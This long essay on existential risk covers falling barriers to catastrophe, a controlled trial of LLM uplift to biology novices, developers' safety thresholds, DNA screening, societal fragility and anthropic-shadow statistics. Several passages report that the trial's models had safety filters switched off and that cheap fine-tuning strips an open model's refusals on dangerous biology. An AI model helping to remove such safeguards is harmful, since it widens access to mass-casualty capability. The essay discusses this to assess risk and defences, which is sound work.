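Many people believe that E is rising. Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this as "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* describes it as a tongue-in-cheek tribute to Gordon Moore, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing at a regular rate.

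Taken literally, the law would lower the IQ threshold by one point every 18 months, from 160 to 145 in about 22 years. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, which is roughly 250,000 people in a world of eight billion. About one in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, which is nearly 11 million people. E would therefore grow more than fortyfold while the threshold fell at a steady rate, because moderately unusual ability is much more common than extreme ability. The same would happen with any barrier that depended on a talent distributed in this way.

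But nobody has measured the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world, and such a threshold may not exist. The three physicists at Livermore were clever enough to design a bomb, but they could not have built it without plutonium.

An online post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, takes the trend seriously but calls the law vague. According to the post, the law goes further than Bostrom's hypothesis, because Bostrom asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were cheap and small, while the law says that their price and size are falling. The post asks whether the rate of decline has been constant since the beginning of science, which seems very unlikely. The writer guesses that the rate depends mostly on economic growth. If so, the growth that lifts people out of poverty also makes the world easier to destroy, and the post leaves open how to weigh that benefit against the danger.

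The economist Robin Hanson doubted that there was any such trend in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post that quotes Bostrom's paper at length. He noted that people in the technology world often warned that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them.

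Hanson later cited two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person alone could not kill more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg reported in 2018 that his index of the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, he found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equal in lethality per dollar, that the heavier weapons needed large support teams, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

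Kelly's claim is a little too strong. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it and killed the other 149 people on board. Nobody could have done that with a sword, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have killed as many. The co-pilot only needed to be in charge of an aircraft, not to be able to build one. A reader of Hanson's post made a similar objection to Sandberg's figures, that thieves do not pay to make what they steal.

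Hanson's challenge is fair, and it should make people more careful about calling the trend obvious. But a flat record of damage by small groups would not show that E for the worst catastrophes will stay low. If the skill required to make a catastrophic weapon had fallen by half since 1990 but was still out of reach for every small group, the number of deaths would be the same as if it had not fallen. To test the law, one would have to measure what people can do, by giving them a task and seeing who completes it.

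If E is growing, the time left is much shorter than the table suggests. Sotos calculates this by adding up the number of capable people over the years. If E grows at a continuous rate r, the risk that would build up over y years at constant E builds up in only ln(1 + ry)/r years. For 10,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, growth of 2 per cent a year reduces the median from 690 years to about 135. If E doubles every ten years, the median is about 56 years. These calculations assume unlimited growth, which is impossible, so they make sense only for short periods.

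In an unfinished draft, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) add that technologies can become more destructive as well as cheaper, so more people get access to worse weapons. As a result, they expect the accumulated risk to grow faster than exponentially. But this expectation follows from their assumption that the technologies improve exponentially, so it doesn't meet Hanson's demand for evidence of the trend itself.

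### A test of what novices can do

AI could raise E without any new discovery in biology, by supplying skill that people lack. Amodei worries about this uplift, which researchers can measure as how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

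The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but provided no teacher or written procedures. The participants also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

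With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. It would have needed well over a thousand people in each group to reliably detect a 1.4-fold improvement on a success rate of 6.6 per cent. So the researchers looked for smaller signs of progress. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

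Using a statistical model that pools all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. With the same statistical model, they estimated that a language model makes completing all three central tasks only about 1.3 times as likely, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for every task would overstate how much language models help with a long project.

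The result fits what historians of biological weapons say about tacit knowledge. The models were often wrong on one of the harder tasks, and people who used them more were not clearly more successful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

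However, five novices with no language model and no teacher completed the central tasks in eight weeks. They were a small minority, but their success suggests that some people can pick up part of the necessary tacit knowledge faster than the history of large weapons programmes implies. They had advantages that a terrorist would lack, including a good laboratory, legal supplies and no need to hide. They also did not have to make anything dangerous, produce it in quantity or release it, so none of them would count towards E.

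The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large advantage at the laboratory bench. It is much weaker evidence about later models. Developers have replaced the models in the trial several times since, and people have had more practice using AI models. A better model might not make the mistakes that held some participants back, although the user would still have to do the physical work. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more because they can tell good advice from bad and already know how to carry it out.

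### The developers' thresholds

AI companies also test their own models and publish reports, called system cards, on the models' abilities and risks. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

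A good plan on paper is far from a guarantee of success in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that most published studies of uplift in people have tested planning and finding information, and that the few laboratory studies were short or had no more than ten participants. The models also gave people a larger advantage in Anthropic's trial, which was done on paper, than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

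Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. The first covers help that would let people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers helping groups with more expertise make something that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

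Helping novices make known weapons raises the number of people who could cause a terrible attack. But most of these people might still be unable to devastate civilisation, since even the influenza pandemic of 1918, the worst of the last century, fell well short of Bostrom's threshold. Help with novel weapons would reach fewer people but could make each of them far more dangerous, and Sotos's E is supposed to count these people. If Montague is right that one step in making a globally catastrophic agent is vastly harder than all the others, the threshold for help with novel weapons matters more for the safety margin than the threshold for help with known ones.

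These judgements are limited evidence, because the companies have a commercial interest in releasing their models and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests. Strict safeguards on a release also do not prove that the model is dangerous, since a company may adopt them because it cannot rule the danger out.

### When AI obeys its users

Nielsen argued in 2025 that whether people will keep control of AI systems, the focus of many discussions of AI risk, is not the fundamental question. Once AI systems could outperform people at almost any mental task and act in the physical world, he argues, they would greatly reduce the expertise and resources needed to make weapons that now require a great deal of both. This would be true even if the systems did exactly what their users wanted, and some users would want terrible things. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo have so far been mostly incompetent, but he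 fears that AI could "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Nielsen agrees that building AI systems to refuse dangerous requests has had some success, but he does not expect it to last. A deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm, as quantum mechanics was for medicine and the atomic bomb, so people will want systems that provide it. Armies, open-source groups and people who object to censorship will disagree about what those systems should refuse. Once people can download a model, they can also remove its restraints cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

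Nielsen concludes that research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also speeds up the development of systems that could put dangerous technologies within everyone's reach. Companies have a reason to pay for this research because it makes AI products more reliable and easier to sell. Nobody profits in the same way from preventing dangerous technologies from spreading, so he thinks the world has too little of that kind of safety.

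A reader of Nielsen's essay replied that developers could align AI with a principle such as not inventing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. People foresaw the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and mirror life well in advance, so a more capable system should be able to do the same. This would work if every powerful system followed the principle. Nielsen worries that some would not, and a few exceptions could be enough to cause a catastrophe if a weapon needs only one user.

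His argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the models in the laboratory trial, so someone who expects AI to stop improving soon has little reason to accept it. For everyone else, the disappointing results of 2025 are weak reassurance, because they show only that the models tested added too little to their users' skill to be dangerous.

### Screening and safeguards

People can also make access harder. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own scenario is that societies will control the equipment for making biological material, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence agencies. Many companies that make DNA to order already check requests against lists of dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are, mostly voluntarily.

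In Sotos's terms, someone who has the knowledge but cannot get the material does not belong in E. A control can keep that person out of E by blocking just one step, as long as there is no easy way round it.

Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, rather than let anyone buy a machine to make it. He would also license amateur biology, and require background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories. Background checks can lower P as well as E, because they may catch some of the people who have the skill and would use it to cause harm. But they can do little about someone who decides to do so after passing them.

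Safeguards on AI models are useful for the same reason, and they don't hinder most legitimate users. Hong and colleagues had to arrange for the companies' filters to be off, so an ordinary customer who asked a dangerous question would probably have got less help than their participants did. But these filters work only while the model stays on the company's computers. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot take it back, and others can copy it at almost no cost. DNA, by contrast, has to be made and delivered, so the seller can check each order. As long as most people still have to buy their DNA, screening orders is more like controlling uranium than controlling information.

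The time such controls gain depends on how fast E is growing. Suppose screening and safeguards together stop nine in ten of the people who could otherwise cause a catastrophe. The number who still could will return to the old level after about 33 years if it doubles every ten years, but after a little over three years if it doubles every year.

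## Does a civilisation able to build such technologies become able to survive them?

Screening and safeguards give society time, and how much that helps depends on what the rest of society does with it. A society learning to make more destructive weapons is usually also learning to make better vaccines, detectors and laws. If protection improves faster than weapons do, civilisation could become safer even as more people acquire dangerous skills.

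### What it takes to build a bomb

The hopeful argument is that the abilities a society needs to build catastrophic technologies also help it survive them. To build the first atomic bombs, the Manhattan Project needed universities, heavy industry, a government that could raise taxes, and more than 100,000 people who could work to a common plan. A society with all of this can also study dangers in advance, pay for defences and enforce rules. If the argument is right, difficulty keeps dangerous technologies away from societies too poor, ignorant or divided to manage them, as well as from most individuals.

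The history of smallpox supports the idea that the abilities to protect and to destroy arrive together. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and for most of history nobody could do much about it. The campaign that eradicated it needed vaccine that survived tropical heat, trained staff in dozens of countries, and help from both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The last natural case was in 1977. But the Soviet government, which had proposed the campaign in 1958, also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

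Sometimes people prepare before any disaster has happened. Sandberg gives the example of quantum computers, which could one day break nearly all the encryption now in use. Cryptographers began working on replacements long before anyone could build a powerful enough machine.

### An urn with antidotes

In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, drawing one black ball is enough to destroy civilisation, although he allows that a later invention can close a vulnerability that an earlier one opened. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok develops this idea by supposing that some balls change the colour of others, so a technology that would destroy one society may do little harm to another that already has the antidote. Cheap vaccines, better masks or a genetically improved immune system could disarm an engineered disease. He suggests that people might survive even easily made nuclear weapons if they could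 construct buildings that resist explosions or live very spread out.

Tabarrok assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own, and concludes that more inventors, working faster, would make civilisation safer. A danger and its antidote are indeed more likely to come out together if more people draw at once, but the benefit may be small. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote, and civilisation ends if the black ball comes out in an earlier round than the antidote. The chance of this is 50 per cent with one ball per round, about 45 per cent with ten, and 25 per cent with 50.

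Inventing faster could help more. If an antidote always arrives 20 inventions after the danger, a society that goes from two inventions a year to four cuts its exposure from ten years to five. One critic replied that a defence must also be put in place after it is invented. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. The first vaccine to pass large trials reached the public in December, when the official death toll was about 1.5 million, and half the world's people did not have a first dose until late 2021. Faster invention would have shortened this delay very little.

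Tabarrok answered that an antidote should mean something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both arrive at once. This definition makes the argument work, but it also makes the premise much harder to believe. Most dangers plausibly have some possible defence, but it is far less obvious that they all have one that people can make and distribute in time.

Sandberg describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When many groups can each take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on its own judgement, one may well take it by mistake. If each of 50 laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective research, because a good vaccine needs only one willing funder. However, protecting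 everyone with it requires governments and ordinary people almost everywhere to cooperate.

### The ozone layer

The agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is one of the best examples of such cooperation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. Countries have stopped nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

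Governments acted on this slow, global danger before it had killed large numbers of people. But their task was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and because the damage built up over decades, which left time to measure it and argue about it. Above all, other gases could replace CFCs and still keep refrigerators cold. A harmless substitute would not satisfy someone who wants to kill millions of people.

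The Montreal Protocol could also survive some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal production, but a ban on a pathogen that could kill billions might fail after a single violation.

### Barely clever enough

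In contrast to the hopeful argument, *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, whichever technologies it discovers. The author thinks the full model could easily be wrong, and asks readers to add "it seems plausible that" to every claim.

Part of the case concerns intelligence. Evolution favoured cleverness, tool use and social life because they brought immediate advantages, not because they would one day lead to cities and laboratories. Nothing makes a species wait once it is clever enough to found a civilisation, so it does so with roughly the least intelligence that civilisation requires. It then gains power much faster than evolution can make it any wiser. The author concedes in a footnote that selection for intelligence may continue after civilisation begins, and so claims only that a young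 civilisation will be near the minimum. (The post also makes a similar claim about physics, that our universe barely permits us to exist.)

This argument is plausible for the people who built the first cities, but it applies less to their descendants, because a species that starts with little wisdom to spare can acquire more. Human brains changed little in the 5,000 or so years between those cities and the atomic bomb, but in that time people invented writing, courts, universities and the experimental method. The physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were probably no cleverer by nature than a Sumerian scribe, but they had the means to answer the question.

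The author replies that competition shapes institutions too, and seldom rewards them for protecting civilisation. The post's example is an imaginary monster, Cthulhu, that will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless countries cooperate to stop it. The evidence for the threat is excellent and countries can afford the defence, but the author still expects humanity to fail, because countries would have to pay now for a benefit that comes much later. Over time, people who take the danger seriously lose influence to those who don't. A leader who pays for the defence falls behind one who spends the money on growth, weapons or popular welfare programmes, and a scientist who works on it falls behind colleagues who publish more papers.

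The author thinks greater intelligence would not change this, because it would help everybody. Cleverer people who cared about survival would have to compete with equally clever people who cared about profit or power and put no resources into protection.

The strongest objection, in the author's view, is that almost any goal requires staying alive to pursue it, so any sufficiently intelligent agent should want to survive, and should want civilisation to survive if it depends on civilisation. Philosophers call this reasoning instrumental convergence. The author accepts it in principle, and agrees that the whole hypothesis would fail if it worked in practice, but thinks it probably works too slowly. People already understand that they need to be alive, yet often act as if they didn't. Those who do act on it are at a disadvantage to rivals who don't. And a civilisation has to learn the lesson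 before it becomes powerful enough to destroy itself.

The post also distinguishes between caring about survival, doing things meant to help, and doing things that actually help. Only the last makes any difference. A reader added that people's wish to stay alive can even work against civilisation, since an individual may gain from a race that endangers everybody.

### How complete is the competition?

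The argument from competition is strongest if anyone who makes a sacrifice loses out to rivals, but several readers of the post doubted that this always happens. One pointed out that bacteria may have to compete without restraint, while a world government could suppress anyone who broke its rules, and that real societies lie somewhere in between. This reader's example was the CFC agreement. The argument implies that we will fail to avert a danger when it is distant and the sacrifice is immediate. Much the same was true of the damage to the ozone layer, but governments solved that problem anyway.

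The same reader argued that preparation is often worthwhile for those who do it. Groups that prepare for pandemics suffer less from them, and if countries often fought with nuclear and biological weapons, they would all have bunkers and vaccines. Another reader suggested that the technology for stopping a distant threat might have enough other uses to cover its cost.

The post's author had partly anticipated this. He or she accepts that competition can reward preparation, as it did when animals evolved immune systems, but only if disasters are frequent enough to learn from and mild enough to leave survivors. The worst technological dangers are rare and severe, so societies may become very good at coping with floods and ordinary epidemics while learning little about a catastrophe that has never happened. Some readers thought societies could also learn from the collapse of their neighbours,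 but others replied that there have been too few societies for this to have much effect.

Another objection is that a society can neglect safety and still spend more on it every year. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year and always spends one-thousandth of its income on preventing catastrophe, it will spend about seven times as much after a century. The author accepted that this follows if the share stays constant, but had argued in the post that competition would push the share down. Even a constant share would not guarantee survival, because spending on dangerous technologies could grow just as fast.

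In the discussion, the author conceded that much of this more optimistic account could easily be correct, and hoped that it was. But the author maintained that civilisation could perish without neglecting every danger, because a few that give no useful warning would be enough. The author also thought it likely that more and more people would gain the power to destroy everything as technology advanced, which is the claim about falling barriers that Hanson wanted to see data for.

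The author wrote with their own country, Ukraine, in mind. In their view, people there who took the threat of invasion seriously lost out to people who did not, and Ukraine survived in 2022 largely because Russia was so incompetent. Ukrainian society then reorganised itself around survival, which it had time to do because the first attack had failed. This is one person's reading of a complicated history, but it shows how both sides of the dispute could be right, since a society can neglect a danger for years and then respond very well if it survives the first attack.

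### The fragile world

One reader recalled an idea from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, that a society which makes everything as efficient as possible has nothing in reserve for an emergency. Manheim develops a similar idea in detail in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Many harmless or useful inventions can together have this effect, even if none of them is a black ball.

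If smaller shocks become able to destroy civilisation, the safety margin shrinks even if every weapon stays just as hard to make. In Sotos's terms, E rises even though nobody has learned anything new.

Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and if one of these failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, remote servers and specialised software. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer might not know what feed is in stock, and thousands of others could have the same problem on the same day.

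The more parts a system depends on, the more likely it is to fail. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ in a given period, the chance that the whole system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing is 18 per cent with 20 parts and 87 per cent with 200.

Engineers know this and add backups. If each of the 200 parts has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance of failure falls to about 2 per cent. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the backup, the chance goes back up to about 20 per cent. Shared causes are easy to miss. Car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory.

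A local failure is still a long way from the collapse of civilisation. Manheim thinks that would require three further conditions:

- people cannot return to simpler systems, because the old equipment and skills have gone;
- failures are rare enough for systems to become too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs;
- failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on the same weak point.

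The second condition means that moderate success can be dangerous. A company that prevents small breakdowns gives its customers longer to become dependent on it, so more will fail with it when it finally fails. A company also can't lose more than it has, however much its failure harms the rest of society, so it will tend to spend less on reliability than society would want.

Manheim says he would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system, if society became so rich that reserves cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find hidden weaknesses easily. He notes that computer networks are already robust because people designed them to be, but he thinks such designs protect mainly against the faults their designers expected.

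Some of the trends that worry him are real. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, report that the number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and that the world's food comes increasingly from a few staple grains, companies and countries. They also point out that trade lets a country with a bad harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, and that new crops and fertilisers have greatly increased yields. They compare the overall effect to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if any do fall, they all will.

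The COVID-19 pandemic closed borders and factories around the world, but most food and electricity supplies kept working. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and passed its earlier level the following year. This is good evidence that modern economies are not already close to collapse. It is weaker evidence about how they would cope with a shock that killed or kept away the people who run power stations and water supplies, which COVID-19 mostly did not do.

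If Manheim is right, policing would do little about this part of the danger, because nobody has to intend the harm. He wants governments to fund technologies that make society more resilient, and to find and repair fragile systems.

### Which side grows faster?

Supporters and critics of the hopeful argument largely agree that technology increases both protection and danger. They disagree about which grows faster, and even a small difference has an enormous effect over time. The calculation in *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, like Sotos's basic model, uses a constant risk. At 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37 per cent.

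Suppose instead that the yearly risk is proportional to destructive capacity divided by protective capacity, and starts at the same level, about one in 10,000. If both capacities grow equally fast, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. If destructive capacity grows by one percentage point a year more than protective capacity, that falls to about 425 years. If protective capacity grows faster by the same margin, the risk shrinks so quickly that civilisation has about a 99 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. No society could keep up either trend for ever, but whether the risk is rising or falling clearly matters more than how low it is today.

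Nobody has measured these two rates. Societies have become much better at protecting people from common dangers, and famines and natural disasters kill a much smaller share of people than they did a hundred years ago. But these disasters are frequent and survivable, the kind that *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* implies societies would learn from. Progress against them is only modest evidence of progress against engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

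For disease, a good measure would be the time from identifying a new pathogen to protecting most people, compared with the time the pathogen takes to spread. Vaccine development has become much faster. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s took about four years to develop, a record at the time, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. Delivery is still slow. By the end of 2021, only about one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Governments could test their speed between pandemics by giving their laboratories and health services an unfamiliar but harmless microbe and timing the response.

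Cost is another possible measure, but comparing the cost per infection with the cost per vaccine dose can mislead, because a contagious virus copies itself. Tabarrok suggests that if a virus cost an attacker $5 per infection, a vaccine at $1 per dose might be a sufficient antidote. The attacker would pay for only the first few infections, however, while vaccinating everyone in the world would cost about $8 billion even at $1 per dose. Defences that don't have to reach each person, such as cleaner indoor air or early detection, might narrow the gap.

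Fragility is easier to test in a single company than in the world. Netflix deliberately switches off parts of its system to check that the rest keeps running, and a government could do something similar with a port or a payment network. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that nobody can know all the connections in the global economy, so some failures will always come as a surprise. Governments can still measure how many days of food a country has stored, how many essential goods come from a single factory, and how long a hospital can operate without the internet. If those numbers get worse every year, civilisation is becoming easier to destroy, however hard the weapons are to make.

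## Does our survival so far show that the margin is real?

Nobody has measured whether protection or destructive power is growing faster, but civilisation has survived so far. Bryan Caplan thinks we can learn a great deal from this, since nobody gets lucky a million times in a row. In a 2016 piece for Econlib, he judges how dangerous something is by first considering the base rate of disasters, then how long the thing has existed without causing one, because "centuries of success deserve heavy weight". Finally, he considers how long people have been predicting that it would end in ruin. He gives more attention to a fear that began ten years ago than to one that began in 1750 and hasn't come true, because the older fear probably shows that people are prone to panic about the subject.

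Caplan's argument has a simpler problem than survivorship bias, the usual objection to it. The record is short, which would limit what it could prove even if it were unbiased.

### Eighty-one clean years

Nobody had the means to destroy civilisation before nuclear weapons existed, so the relevant record covers at most 81 years, starting in 1945. If the annual hazard rate was a constant h, the chance of surviving all 81 years was (1 − h)^81.

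| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The 95 per cent upper bound on the annual rate is 3.6 per cent, because any higher rate would have given us less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long. That bound is not very comforting, since at 3.6 per cent a year civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 19 years.

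Our survival since 1945 almost rules out an annual rate of 10 per cent, but it barely separates the lower rates from one another. The chance of surviving this long was about 92 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year and 44 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. By Bayes's rule, our survival therefore shifts the odds by about two to one in favour of the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now put about 68 per cent on the lower one. The difference matters a lot, since civilisation has an even chance of lasting 69 years at the higher rate and 690 at the lower.

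Sandberg's calculation in *Observer selection effects* gives a similar result for nuclear war. He first treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for 70 years without nuclear war, leaving out 1945. The average estimate is about 1.4 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.07 to 4.1 per cent, so the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Another 11 years without nuclear war lower the average only to 1.2 per cent.

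If humanity had faced a million separate chances of ruin, as Caplan's phrase implies, the same reasoning would put the risk below about three in a million each time, and his argument would be very good. If each year counts as one trial, it would take about 3,000 years without ruin to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent a year. Even a count of 81 years is probably too high, because the early arsenals held only a few small bombs. If we count from 1960, when the superpowers had hydrogen bombs in large numbers, the bound rises to 4.4 per cent a year.

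A longer record would still not show that difficulty is what has protected us. Survival limits only the product of Sotos's E, the number of people who could end civilisation, and P, the yearly chance that each of them does. A clean record could therefore mean that hardly anyone is able to cause a catastrophe, or that the people who are able hold back. The leaders of the United States and Russia have had the means for decades and have held back. Difficulty has given no safety margin in their case, and the record suggests only that each has had less than about a 2 per cent chance per year of using those means. For everyone else, the record fits both explanations.

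### What survivors cannot see

Caplan offered to bet against anyone with gloomy expectations. A reader pointed out that if Caplan won he would collect the money, but if the reader won they would both be dead. The historical record has the same problem, because nobody would be alive to read one in which the world had ended.

Sandberg illustrates this kind of bias with the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damaged aircraft in the Second World War. Wald advised putting armour where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Someone who considered only the returning planes would have thought those parts were the safest.

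Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the error could be for catastrophes. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a certain catastrophe during some past period and a 10% chance that observers survive it if it happens. The catastrophe happens on 500 planets, and observers survive on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets that escaped it gives 550 with observers who can study the past. These observers find a catastrophe on only 50 of the 550, or one in 11. The true chance was one in two, so anyone who took the observed frequency at face value would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

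In general, a proportion 1 − P of planets escape the catastrophe and a proportion PQ suffer it and keep their observers. Among planets with observers, the share that find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

and the true probability P is larger than this by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. If the catastrophe always kills everybody, no observer will find one in its own planet's past, whether it strikes one planet in a thousand or nearly all of them. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. Their examples are mostly natural. For instance, we will not find the crater of an asteroid 100 kilometres wide that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here if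 one had hit.

The formula shows no bias for a lesser disaster at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which would kill 15 per cent of humanity. The survivors would certainly know about it, so Q and the factor would both be 1. The objection has more force if we count people rather than planets, so that Q is the share of people who survive. Even then, with Q at 0.85 and P at 0.5, the factor is only 1.09, and it can't exceed 1.18 however rare the disaster is. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" would kill more than 90 per cent of people, so Q would fall below 0.1 and, with P still at 0.5, the factor would be back above 5.5.

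The survivorship objection is therefore serious for extinction and near-extinction, but it makes almost no difference to the risk of devastation in Bostrom's sense. If a war or a pathogen had killed a billion people in 1975, the survivors would have recorded it. The record of such disasters is short, but we can take it more or less at face value.

Nuclear war could fall on either side of this line, depending on how many people would survive it. Sandberg fears that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate enough to prevent farming for nearly a decade, which might leave few survivors. In his simple model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and at the most dangerous level a war can break out that leaves no observers. At every level, tension is as likely to rise as to fall. But observers in the worlds that survive look back on a past in which it fell more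 often than it rose, so they might conclude that crises tend to calm down by themselves. This bias is greater when war is more likely in the model, and it affects the distant past more than recent years. Sandberg therefore thinks that current estimates of the risk of nuclear war, though already unsettling, may be too low.

### The firing squad

Some people go further and say that our survival provides no evidence at all. An online post, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, responds to a writer who had pointed out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. It argues that such predictions must have failed in any world where someone is alive to check them, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If this is right, the last step of Caplan's method is worthless, and so is the two-to-one shift, at least for extinction.

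A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie makes this hard to accept. In a passage quoted by the website Tough Questions Answered, he imagines that you face a firing squad with fifty guns trained on you. The guns fire, and you survive. You could not have observed any other outcome, because a single hit would have killed you. Yet you would surely want to know why every shot missed, and might suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. Leslie was writing about why the universe is suitable for life, but his example applies to any argument from survival.

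Some invented numbers show why the suspicion is reasonable. If each marksman is trying to hit you and has a 10 per cent chance of missing, the chance that all fifty miss is 1 in 10^50. If they have agreed to miss, it is close to 1. So even if you had given such an agreement a one in a million chance beforehand, you should now be almost certain of it. You could only consider the question if you had survived, but your survival is still far more probable if they agreed to miss than if they were trying to hit you.

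The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates the point with Russian roulette. You play with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You survive the first round and have to play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Surviving gives you a reason to keep the same gun, because of every 2,000 people who play, about 1,000 survive the first round, and nearly all of them are holding the safer gun. If they all keep the gun they have, about 998 will survive the second round, compared with about two if they all switch.

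### Why the shadow cancels out

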